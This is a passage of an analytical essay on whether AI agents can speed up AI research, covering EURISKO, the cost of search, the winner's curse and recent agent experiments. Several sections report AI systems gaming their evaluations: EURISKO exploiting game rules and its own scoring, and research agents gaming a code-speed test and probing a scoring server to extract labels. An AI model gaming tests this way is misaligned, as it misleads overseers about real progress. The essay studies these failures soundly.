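Hanson also pointed to the record of people who built tools for building tools. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, proposed creating computer tools that a team would use to improve those same tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few plans for self-improvement have started so well, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation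 was that a few key insights are never enough, because effective tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A computer might make its user 10% better at some tasks, but people still did most of the work of designing the next computer, so k was well below 1. Hanson thought 10% was far too low. If Yudkowsky's explanation is right, Engelbart's failure is no longer a guide once the tools do most of the design work. But something would still have to find Hanson's thousands of small insights.

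Yudkowsky brought EURISKO into the debate as perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, and one that still stopped making progress. Douglas Lenat wrote it at Stanford as the successor to AM, a 1976 program that explored elementary mathematics. According to Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, AM seems to have stalled because it couldn't discover powerful new rules of thumb, or heuristics, for the fields it opened up. EURISKO was supposed to discover heuristics as well.

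*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) explains why AM had worked. AM represented each mathematical idea as a short program in the language Lisp, and made new ideas by altering the programs. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small alteration often produced another meaningful idea. Once the programs grew from a couple of lines to half a page, a smaller share of the alterations produced meaningful ideas. When Lenat applied the same alterations to heuristics, which were longer still, nearly all the results were useless. The success rate recovered only after years of work on a new format, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. As in architecture search, much of the success came from the way people had set up the search space.

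EURISKO's best-known result came from a war game called Traveller, in which players design a fleet under long, complicated rules. The program altered a fleet, simulated battles and kept the winners. Its alterations were random at first, but it then extracted patterns from the winning fleets and used them to restrict later alterations. The search took 1,300 hours of computer time. Lenat inspected the results after each overnight run and removed bad heuristics. He gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%. Most opponents in the 1981 tournament brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons, and it won. A very different fleet won again in 1982 under changed rules.

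Lenat acknowledged that EURISKO had found loopholes in the game rather than real principles of naval design. Under one rule, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough. The program also exploited its own scoring system. One new heuristic reached almost the highest possible rating by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Lenat had to put part of the code off limits to the program, as Karpathy later did with autoresearch's evaluation code.

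Lenat also found that EURISKO always caused bugs when it rewrote the code that controlled it, which strongly supports Hanson's remark about power without wisdom. But in a simulation of biological evolution, Lenat found that random mutation made almost no progress while mutation guided by heuristics progressed quickly, which supports Yudkowsky's view of the value of informed proposals.

None of this evidence is very secure. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) notes that AM's apparent promise was not fulfilled and that no generation of automated mathematicians followed. A 2009 forum post, *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, complained that nobody, to the poster's knowledge, had ever confirmed EURISKO's results. Lenat also corrected the program every morning, so it is hard to say what it would have done alone.

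Yudkowsky thought EURISKO stalled because it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people cross a search space quickly. Hanson instead found Lenat's own explanation plausible, which was that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat then spent decades having people enter common-sense knowledge by hand into a system called Cyc.

Language models take in an enormous amount of knowledge from text, which changes the situation Lenat described. If EURISKO stalled because it lacked knowledge, the explanation Hanson favoured, then it is a weaker precedent for research agents than it was for the AI systems of 2008. On Yudkowsky's explanation, that EURISKO lacked insight, the precedent is weaker only if the models' knowledge amounts to insight, which is much less clear. Neither explanation gives any reason to think that better-informed systems will stop exploiting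 their scores.

### The dispute today

Lambert makes a good case for carrying the old record over. He was responding to *AI 2027*, which forecasts that AI will speed up AI research up to a hundredfold within a few years, including the time needed to train models. Lambert argues that this would require programming difficulty and computing efficiency to be the only limits on research. In practice, researchers look through data, build intuitions and sometimes launch a large training run on a hunch. AI systems, by contrast, are moving towards "rapid cycles of trial and error to optimize very narrow signals", such as a loss or a test score. That can make a model somewhat better, but Lambert doesn't think it leads anyone to attempt something like GPT-3.

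Lambert's work gives an example of what such a search might miss. While developing the Tülu 3 models, he and his colleagues found that a small set of artificial instruction-following data also improved mathematics and reasoning. They were not following a score when they found this, and Lambert calls it a lucky find. But an agent running many more experiments might have more lucky finds, provided it measured enough things to notice them.

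Lambert's other argument is that progress has closely followed the growth in computing power. Companies are short of chips, use most of them on fairly predictable improvements to the next model, and are unlikely to give AI agents billions of dollars' worth for research. This argument doesn't depend on how good the agents' ideas are, so it is a stronger reason for carrying over the old record than the continued use of trial and error. But it is partly a prediction about companies' choices, which could change if agents proved better than people at using the chips.

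The argument against carrying the record over starts with Karpathy's reply to his critics that a language model brings prior knowledge, writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. These differences matter because they correspond to problems the earlier searches had. A language model can immediately describe the techniques that AutoML-Zero took days to find, and it can write the operations that were missing from Lion's search space.

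A language model's advantage over blind search is clearest for ideas that people have already written down. Lenat advised applying EURISKO to fields that people had hardly explored, because it was tireless and had few preconceptions. In well-studied mathematics, it found no powerful new heuristics specific to the subject. A language model has nearly the opposite strengths, since it knows most about the fields people have studied most thoroughly. It should therefore catch up with existing research far faster than a blind search would. But the example of AutoML-Zero gives little evidence of how much faster it will go beyond that research.

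Drexler argues that automation runs along a spectrum, with no sharp line between old methods and new. The spectrum extends from AutoML software that handles routine tuning to tools that help produce something new. Improvements accumulate across many tools, which people connect. Drexler adds that removing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, while removing all of them would be a revolution. For example, if writing code and running experiments each take half of a project's time, instant coding would only double the pace.

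This suggests forecasting each type of task separately. The record of tuning software applies almost unchanged to an agent adjusting a learning rate, but it is much less informative about an agent that reads a paper and designs an experiment to test the paper's explanation. Drexler places architecture search near the inventive end of the spectrum, which seems generous given how little the search often added to the search space people had designed. He also gives no rate of progress, so his account is equally consistent with tools accumulating slowly or quickly.

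### Looking for causes that persist

During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky defended what he called the weak inside view, which holds that detailed predictions are unreliable when people understand the causes poorly, but that past outcomes are also a bad guide when the causes have changed a lot. This suggests that a record carries over to a new method to the extent that the causes behind it persist.

Whether each old result carries over depends on whether the new method still faces the obstacle that produced it. AutoML-Zero needed a long search to find familiar techniques because its proposals were uninformed, so its record is weak evidence about a system that starts out knowing those techniques. VeLO failed on large models because its designers had only enough compute to train it on small tasks. An agent that tests its ideas on small models runs the same risk, however well it reasons, unless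 it has the compute for larger tests or can predict which results will hold. Some optimizers looked good only because they were compared with a badly tuned rival, and an agent can make that mistake as easily as a person.

Experiments can check a claim about causes, although a partisan could choose causes as selectively as reference classes. Lehman and colleagues compared random mutation with a language model on the same broken programs, and Lenat ran his simulated evolution with and without heuristics. Each comparison shows what better proposals contribute when the task stays the same. No comparable experiment can show whether research agents belong in a reference class with architecture search or with newly hired staff.

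The test covers only causes that someone has identified. Much of the value of the outside view is that past results also reflect obstacles nobody thought to list, and some of those may persist. So even if every known cause of the old disappointments were gone, it would still be reasonable to expect somewhat less from research agents than a list of their advantages suggests.

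## How better proposals change the cost of search

Better proposals and cheaper tests both make a search more productive, and a short calculation shows how much each can contribute. Suppose a search tests candidates one at a time. Each test costs c, and each candidate has a probability p, the hit rate, of being a real improvement. Let N be the expected number of tests needed to find one. The search always runs at least one test, and with probability 1 − p it fails and has to start again. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. The expected cost of one real improvement is therefore

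c / p.

The idea is older than AutoML. Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, measures how hard a problem is for a machine by dividing the time needed to generate and test a solution by the probability the machine assigns to it. In one example, a test takes a millionth of a second and the solution has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, so the search takes about 330 years. If the machine has learned enough from earlier problems to describe solutions in half as many bits, the probability rises to 10⁻⁸ and the search takes under two minutes.

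Learning makes such a difference there because a test costs almost nothing. Machine learning experiments are rarely like that.

### What knowledge saves

The table applies the formula to the rarest good programs in AutoML-Zero and to autoresearch. According to VentureBeat, autoresearch's agent tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 improvements. The second and fourth rows are hypothetical and assume that each search's tests cost more.

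| Hit rate (p) | Cost of one test (c) | Expected cost of one improvement (c/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10¹² | 1/10,000 of a second on one processor core | About 3 core-years |
| 1 in 10¹² | 5 GPU-minutes | About 9.5 million GPU-years |
| 1 in 35 | 5 GPU-minutes | About 3 GPU-hours |
| 1 in 35 | 10,000 GPU-hours | 350,000 GPU-hours |

A search with a hit rate of one in a trillion is possible only if each test is tiny, whereas at one in 35 a single GPU can find an improvement in an afternoon. But the two rates come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much a language model improves the hit rate. AutoML-Zero's random programs were built from scratch, while autoresearch started with training code that already worked. Even random changes to that code would probably succeed far more often than once in a trillion tries.

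The limit on further gains is more certain, because p can't exceed 1 and so each improvement takes at least one test. In the last row, perfect proposals would cut the compute from 350,000 GPU-hours to 10,000, a factor of 35. Knowledge can thus remove the need to test many failed proposals, but not the compute needed to test the successful ones. Karpathy's own claim for autoresearch also depends on efficient testing. Kahn reports that Karpathy thinks swarms of agents can improve any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient proxy.

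The hit rate also changes during a search, as the easy improvements run out. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for a task. Starting from a one-sentence instruction on a question-classification task, the models improved it with at least 75% of their first rewrites. In later rounds, across all the settings tested, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. Using stronger models made little difference to these figures.

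The ratio c/p also doesn't measure the size of the improvements. An agent that proposes only safe changes worth a tenth of a percent each could have a high hit rate and still contribute less than a researcher who fails 99 times and then invents a much better architecture.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Raising p requires some knowledge of the problem, and a well-known theorem makes this precise. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. They proved that all search methods perform equally well on average over these problems, provided that one counts only tests of new candidates. In symbols, for any two methods a₁ and a₂,

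Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where f is a problem, d is the list of scores that a method has seen after m tests, and the sums run over all problems.

A small case shows why. With three candidates, A, B and C, each either good or bad, there are eight possible problems. Any method that tests two different candidates will find a good one in six of the eight. Using the first result to choose the second candidate doesn't help. If A is bad, four problems remain possible, and B is good in two of them and C in two, so there is no reason to prefer either. Over all possible problems, the results of earlier tests don't help predict which untested candidates are good.

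A method that beats random search on some problems must therefore do worse than random search on others. Any overall advantage comes from a fit between the method and the problems it actually meets. Wolpert and Macready express this by weighting each problem by its probability P(f):

P(d | m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, a) P(f).

The first factor describes how the method behaves on each problem, and the second describes how often that problem arises. A method does well when it scores well on the problems that arise most often.

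The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out a general research agent. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that if all the problems in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average exactly when the set is closed under permutation. This means that for every problem in the set, every version with the same scores shuffled among the candidates is also in the set. Practical problems are unlikely to form such a set. In machine learning, for example, two nearly identical learning rates usually give similar results, and shuffling the scores would destroy that pattern.

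But as Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, showing that real problems are not uniformly distributed does not justify any particular search method. The method has to match the patterns in those problems. In blind search, that match came mostly from the people who designed the search space, whereas a language model supplies some of it from its training data.

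Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, suggest that this fit could be quite broad. They discuss the version of the theorem for learning from data, not for search. They argue that real problems tend to produce data with short descriptions, and they found that language models are more likely to generate simple sequences, even before training. One learner may then suit many problems. Wolpert had objected that earlier arguments of this type merely assume a particular distribution of problems. He is right, but it is reasonable to assume that simple patterns are more common in the world. That assumption is too general, though, for an agent to predict from it which change to an optimizer will work.

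### If the fit comes from published work

More specific knowledge about optimizers has to come from somewhere, and for a language model the obvious source is published papers and code. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, derived how much past data can speed up an ideal search:

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D).

Here h is the sequence of steps that leads to the solution, D is the past data, and I(h : D) is the number of bits by which D shortens the description of h. Each bit saved halves the search.

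The rarest good programs in AutoML-Zero were about one in 10¹², or roughly one in 2⁴⁰, so picking out an idea that rare takes about 40 bits of information. If published work supplies 30 of those bits, finding the idea still takes about a thousand tests. The missing 10 bits matter far more when each test takes more compute. A thousand five-minute tests take about 85 GPU-hours, while a thousand tests of 10,000 GPU-hours each take about 10 million.

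A proposer that relies on published work should therefore have a lower hit rate when ideas depend on more unpublished information. Its hit rate may still be higher than that of blind search, because new ideas usually have familiar parts. For example, a proposer that already knew AdamW and signSGD would have had little left to find in Lion except the pair of mixing factors.

Learning from published work can also reduce the hit rate. If a field's usual approach is wrong for some problem, a model that has learned it will keep proposing the wrong kind of change, and random search may do better.

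An agent isn't limited to what others have published, however, because its own results add to D. Solomonoff's machine works this way, updating its probabilities after each problem it solves. Human researchers also get beyond the literature this way. But each new result takes an experiment that costs c, so getting the knowledge that matters most for original work adds to the cost of search.

Achille and Soatto assume that a reliable checker can score any proposed solution, as a proof checker can for a proposed proof. Tests in machine learning are less reliable, which changes what a search can achieve on a given budget.

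### The best of many noisy results

Two training runs that differ only in their random seeds give slightly different scores. When a search tests many candidates and keeps the top scorer, the winning score tends to be partly luck, so it overstates the gain. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Hu and Tang give a formula for its size, which is simplest when the errors of different candidates are independent. Suppose the candidates' true effects have an average of zero and a standard deviation s, and each test adds noise with standard deviation e. The measured effects then have standard deviation σ = √(s² + e²). The highest measured effect among K candidates is κσ on average, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve. Only a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of that apparent gain is real.

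Suppose 700 candidates have true effects with a standard deviation of 0.1% and are tested with noise of 0.2%. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of autoresearch. The measured effects then have a standard deviation σ of about 0.224%, and the best of 700 draws is expected to fall κ ≈ 3.14 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to improve performance by about 0.70%. True effects account for only 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or one fifth, of the measured variance, so the winner's expected true improvement is about 0.14%.

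Raising the number of candidates to 7,000 would help little, because the winner would be worth only about 0.17%. A better use of the original 700 tests would be to test 175 candidates four times each and average the results. That halves the noise, and the winner is then worth about 0.19%. A search that can generate ideas with very little effort may therefore do better by testing fewer of them more times each.

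The problem is worse when most proposals do harm. Hu and Tang show that, with independent noise, a search should accept a change only if its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s², where μ is the average true effect of a proposal. If μ is −0.1% in the example above, the threshold is 0.4%. A change that measures 0.3% better would then probably make things worse, but a loop that keeps every apparent improvement would accept it.

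Hu and Tang compared the final scores from such loops with accuracy on 600 questions that the loops never used for selection. When a loop chose between rewrites by testing them on the same 16 questions every time, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points too high. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

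Making the loops choose better was harder. Larger selection sets led to larger real gains on question classification but not on mathematics problems. None of the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried beat keeping the best apparent improvement, possibly because a candidate that scores well by luck raises the score later candidates must beat. That would make the simple rule stricter than it looks, though it could also block real improvements. The experiments used small models to rewrite instructions, so the sizes of the errors may not carry over to training experiments, but any loop that selects on noisy scores has the same bias.

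### Precise tests of the wrong thing

Repeating a test reduces noise, but it doesn't help if the test is a misleading proxy.

One formula covers both problems. If the small-scale scores and the large-scale effects follow bell curves centred on zero, the best of K candidates is worth on average

ρsκ

at large scale, where s is now the standard deviation of the large-scale effects and ρ is their correlation with the small-scale scores. In the noisy example ρ was about 0.45, which gives the same 0.14%. Now suppose the small test has no noise at all, but its scores have a correlation of only 0.2 with the large-scale effects. The best of 700 candidates is then worth about 0.06%, however often anyone repeats the test.

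A gain that holds only at small scale is harder to detect than one caused by noise, because it is real and every repetition confirms it. Only larger runs reveal the problem, as they did for Lion and VeLO. Better proposals still help by raising the average quality of the candidates tested, but a small-scale test that poorly predicts large-scale performance does little to identify the best of them.

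No general principle guarantees that a proxy will be informative. Wolpert compares two scientists who choose between learning methods by testing them on held-out data. One picks the method with the lowest error, and the other picks the one with the highest. They do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Almost everyone would rightly side with the first scientist, but that choice assumes that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. A researcher who trusts small training runs similarly assumes that large runs will resemble them, and that assumption has often failed.

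### Agents that design their own tests

The test is fixed in all these calculations. That was correct for blind search, because people designed the test and the search ran it. A research agent could also lower c and raise ρ by designing better experiments. This is the strongest reason to expect its record to differ from that of the old searches.

Better tests have made search much faster before. Real and colleagues made their search four times as fast by recognizing duplicate programs, and gained another factor of five by abandoning weak ones early. An agent could look for similar savings throughout its work by stopping hopeless runs early, repeating only close comparisons, and running small experiments to find out why a change helps. Those experiments might indicate whether the benefit will last at a larger scale.

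Screening candidates with small tests can greatly reduce the compute needed to find an improvement. In the earlier case, one candidate in 35 is a real improvement and a full test takes 10,000 GPU-hours, so finding one takes about 350,000 GPU-hours. Suppose an agent devises a small test that takes 100 GPU-hours and passes 90% of real improvements and 10% of other candidates. To find one real improvement, the agent must screen about 39 candidates, which takes 3,900 GPU-hours. About five of them pass and go on to full tests, which take another 48,000. The total is about 52,000 GPU-hours, with no change in the quality of the ideas. If the small test passed real improvements no more often than other candidates, screening would increase the compute needed.

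The agent can also combine several changes in one full test. Karpathy applied all 20 of autoresearch's changes to a larger model at once, and Kahn reports that it trained 11% faster. One such run takes far less compute than 20 separate runs, but it can't show which of the changes helped.

The main difficulty is that testing a new proxy takes large runs. If an agent compared small and large results for 20 changes, at 10,000 GPU-hours per large run, the large runs would take 200,000 GPU-hours. With an observed correlation of 0.5, the true value could still plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1 to nearly 0.8. Records of past runs would reduce the compute needed, but they may be misleading about new kinds of change. Human researchers have worked on this problem for years and may already have found the easiest savings. An agent that designs its own test may also, like EURISKO, find a way to score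 well without achieving anything.

Autoresearch can't settle the question, because its agent isn't allowed to change the test. A better experiment would give agents and human researchers the same list of proposed changes and the same computing budget, and let them decide only how to test the changes. If the argument is right, the changes the agents select should bring larger gains at full scale than those the researchers select, even for new kinds of change that weren't used to design the tests.

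For better proposals to make search more efficient in ordinary research, the computing used per confirmed full-scale improvement of a given size would have to fall faster than it did when people designed the experiments. That total has to include failed ideas, screening and the runs that check the proxies. More experiments or better scores on small models would not be enough, since both can happen while each full-scale improvement takes as much computing as before.

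## What language-model-guided search has found since 2023

Most of the evidence about language-model-guided search comes from the systems' developers. Their reports are good evidence that a result is possible but much weaker evidence of how often such results occur, because developers choose which searches to write up and rarely count the ones that found nothing.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, shows why it can matter to count failed runs. People wrote most of a program, and a language model repeatedly rewrote one short function inside it. An automatic test scored each version, and the model was shown some of the best ones before writing the next. The best-known result was a cap set, a collection of points on a grid with no three in a line. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512 in only four of 140 runs.

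Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which introduced FunSearch's successor, describes FunSearch as the first demonstration that language models can help discover new, provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem. That 97% of FunSearch's runs failed doesn't undermine this claim, since anyone can check a cap set once it has been found. But a reader who heard only about a successful run would have badly overestimated the next run's chance of success.

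### Tests that measure the goal itself

The successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole codebases. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an evolutionary system in which a language model mutates the code and the user typically provides the evaluator. The loop is otherwise close to AutoML-Zero's.

Google uses several of the results in its own computing. By May 2025, a rule for scheduling jobs in its data centres had been running for more than a year, recovering on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another program made a matrix multiplication routine in the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The routine therefore took up only about 5% of training time, so making it instantaneous would have saved only that much.

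Gemini models also power AlphaEvolve, so this is a small case of AI speeding up the training of its own successors. But training a model 1% faster doesn't make it better at proposing the next change. The formula from the 2008 debate uses k for the size of each further gain relative to the last, and k is probably very small here.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. The system had found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a task that had previously taken people months, and had reduced by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes. The payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That speedup is hard to interpret without knowing how efficient Klarna's code was beforehand.

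These gains held up in production partly because Google chose problems that could be tested reliably. A routine's running time in a test is a good guide to its running time in use, and engineers can verify that a simplified circuit still computes the right answer. Google didn't have to predict a large model's behavior from a small one's. AlphaEvolve's record is therefore good evidence that language models can improve heavily used code, but it provides little evidence about how they cope with misleading proxies.

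Neither announcement includes the number of candidates tested or projects that failed. The closest figure to a success rate comes from AlphaEvolve's results on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on roughly 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. But people chose these problems, and every problem needed solutions that a program could score.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source program of the same kind as AlphaEvolve that matched or beat its reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so some of this performance doesn't depend on Google's private system.

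### Small models standing in for large ones

ASI-ARCH, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, is the closest modern counterpart to neural architecture search. Its language models write new designs as code, whereas older systems chose from a preset list of options. One part proposes and programs a design, another trains it and fixes errors, and a third analyses the result for the next round. The system can also consult about 150 notes that summarize some 100 research papers.

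The designs had to be forms of linear attention, in which computation grows in proportion to the length of a text rather than its square. Xu and colleagues started from an existing design, DeltaNet, and tested 1,773 alternatives in models of 20 million parameters. Of these, 1,350 passed the first filters. They tried about 150 at 340 million parameters, labelled 105 of those state of the art, and trained five at 1.3 billion. The best of the five beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 percentage points over 14 tests. Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points.

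*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) lists the paper under its original, grander title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. The paper's results don't justify the comparison to AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players.

The 105 designs can't all be the best, so "state of the art" must mean that each one beat the existing designs in Xu and colleagues' own test. They also found that the number of such designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and concluded that breakthroughs grow steadily with computing. But any search with a constant chance of beating a fixed score in each experiment would produce the same pattern, even if its best design never improved. Scores on the smallest models did keep rising, which is better evidence of progress.

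The five finalists' average lead over DeltaNet also shrank, from 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search to 0.29 on six new ones. One finalist was only 0.07 points ahead of DeltaNet overall and scored below Mamba2. Differences this small may be partly noise. Gated DeltaNet, a later refinement by human researchers, scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet in the same comparison.

Efficiency is a more serious problem, because people want linear attention for its efficiency. The five finalists trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42 to 99% more memory. Xu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text. In the same time on the same hardware, DeltaNet could have trained on roughly 20 to 50% more text than the finalists, which might have erased their advantage.

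A test on other types of model gave more encouraging results. Xu and colleagues turned patterns from the best designs into general rules and applied them to three other architectures, each with 340 million parameters. GLA improved by 2.05 points, Mamba2 by 0.35 and HGRN2 by 0.14, though each figure is for a variant that they had selected.

According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), Karpathy's autoresearch agent worked on a depth-12 version of his nanochat model, and he then applied its 20 changes to a depth-24 version. The time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This result is useful because it measures actual training time, but doubling the depth of a small model is a milder test of scaling than those VeLO failed.

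Most changes in autoresearch runs look like tuning. Garry's List reproduces the log of another run, in which the agent kept 15 of 83 changes. The agent halved the batch size, lengthened the period over which the learning rate falls, raised several learning rates and limited some attention layers to shorter stretches of text. The time fell further, to 1.65 hours, in the round where Karpathy told the agent to draw on an existing project.

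The same tool had a hit rate of one in 35 in one log and about one in six in the other. The difference probably depends more on how well tuned the starting code was and how long the search ran than on the agent. Kahn mentions an even shorter run by Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, who reported a 19% gain on a company model after 37 experiments. The gain may have been so large after so few attempts mainly because the original model had plenty of room for improvement.

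### Better experiments with familiar ideas

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. On its optimizer track, contestants may change the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning rate schedule and the initial weights. The winner reaches a fixed validation loss in the fewest training steps. The contest is unusually useful for observing agents at work because human contestants publish their methods and keep improving the record.

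In spring 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect entered two coding agents in the nanogpt speedrun, one running GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the starting point was 3,500 steps for the reference version of Muon and 3,225 for the best public record. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human record that had meanwhile reached 2,990.

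The agents owed much of this to other contestants. The record-setting recipe included Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had published during the contest. Claude found it only because Prime Intellect restarted the agent, which then checked the latest public entries. Staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or move an agent off a single method. In one phase, staff required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

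Prime Intellect suspected that access to public entries might be discouraging new ideas, so it ran a second experiment without the internet. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, covers 153 runs with 18 models. The agents started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps, while the latest human claim was 2,600. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Even without the internet, the models still knew whatever optimizer research had been in their training data.

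The best agents differed from the rest mostly in how they ran experiments. Weaker agents abandoned an idea after one unlucky random seed or because their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5 gave up on one useful technique twice because of its own bugs. Stronger agents repeated borderline tests, removed components that had stopped helping, and returned to failed ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Claude Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had tried before.

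Prime Intellect's runs are direct evidence that agents can make their own tests more efficient, which blind search never could. Prime Intellect gave the agents a slightly too large estimate of the variation between runs. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation. In 42, it also discovered that repeating the same recipe with the same seed gave slightly different results, and that this variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds. Prime Intellect had deliberately not told the agents this. An agent that knows it can compare two recipes on one seed and detect smaller improvements with the same amount of computing.

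Agents can also design misleading tests. Kimi K3 built a small numerical simulation of one step in Muon and found coefficients that made the calculation far more accurate. In real training, those coefficients made the loss slightly worse. The agent caught the error because a full training run took little enough compute to use as a check. Training a frontier model would take too much.

Even these results call for some caution. Prime Intellect ran most models at least three times and continued only the most promising run, so 2,726 steps is a best case. Two runs of the same model were typically 54 steps apart after 24 hours. The contest also measures steps rather than time, and the experiments used a single model size. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that the methods would scale.

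### Agents that rewrite agents

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tried to improve the research agent itself. In their system, AIDE², an outer agent proposes changes to an inner agent's code. The evaluator then gives the inner agent a fixed dollar budget for a set of AI research tasks and grades its solutions on data it hasn't seen. The changes affect only the code around the language models, which stay the same throughout. That code decides, for example, what information goes into a prompt and which solution to work on next.

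In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco AI had developed by hand over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the hand-built one on four benchmarks not used in the search, including a weather-forecasting task unlike any of the selection tasks.

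The improvements were practical. The original agent put its full history into most prompts. The final agent used short summaries instead, which made typical prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter and left more money for experiments. It also divided its effort among several strategies, using a selection rule from 2002. The system also accepted a change meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score, but that change never affected a choice in the later tests. An earlier version, from step 47, beat the final agent on two of the four new benchmarks, so the last two accepted rewrites may have helped mainly on the selection tasks.

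Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether the agents found real improvements or merely good scores. They asked each agent to speed up small pieces of graphics-chip code, then put that code into complete training programs to see how much of the speedup remained. The original agent had gamed the test in 55% of cases, the agent produced by the search in 32%, and the hand-built agent in 39%. There were only 38 cases, so the gap between the search-produced and hand-built agents is just three cases, but the improvement over the original agent is larger. This is an encouraging sign that a search can produce agents less prone to gaming a test, even when nobody selects for that.

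To test for recursive self-improvement, Srikanth and colleagues had the agent from step 47 run the outer loop and compared it with the hand-built agent that had produced it. After three runs each, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent may have reached its level in fewer steps, but the runs varied too much to tell. Many more runs would settle the question, but Srikanth and colleagues say they would cost too much.

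### A large gain that was hard to carry over

The most dramatic gain came from Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (this is Jiaxin Wen, not the Wen of the optimizer comparison). They gave AI agents a problem from alignment research, which is how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

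The best possible score is what the student achieves when it trains on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the best possible score despite the teacher's mistakes.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. People gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still did nearly three times as well as the researchers.

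The two efforts differed greatly in size, and the agents could submit unlimited answers to the scoring server, which some used to cheat. One agent changed its answer to a single question at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct labels. Another tried many random seeds and used the luckiest model to train the next generation. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries. Even without cheating, hundreds of hours of selection on the same test would inflate the winning score somewhat.

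Results on new datasets are therefore more informative. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline there. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production tools, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They tested only one idea, in a simple form, so this is weak evidence that the methods can't work at that scale, though the result repeats the pattern of Lion and VeLO.

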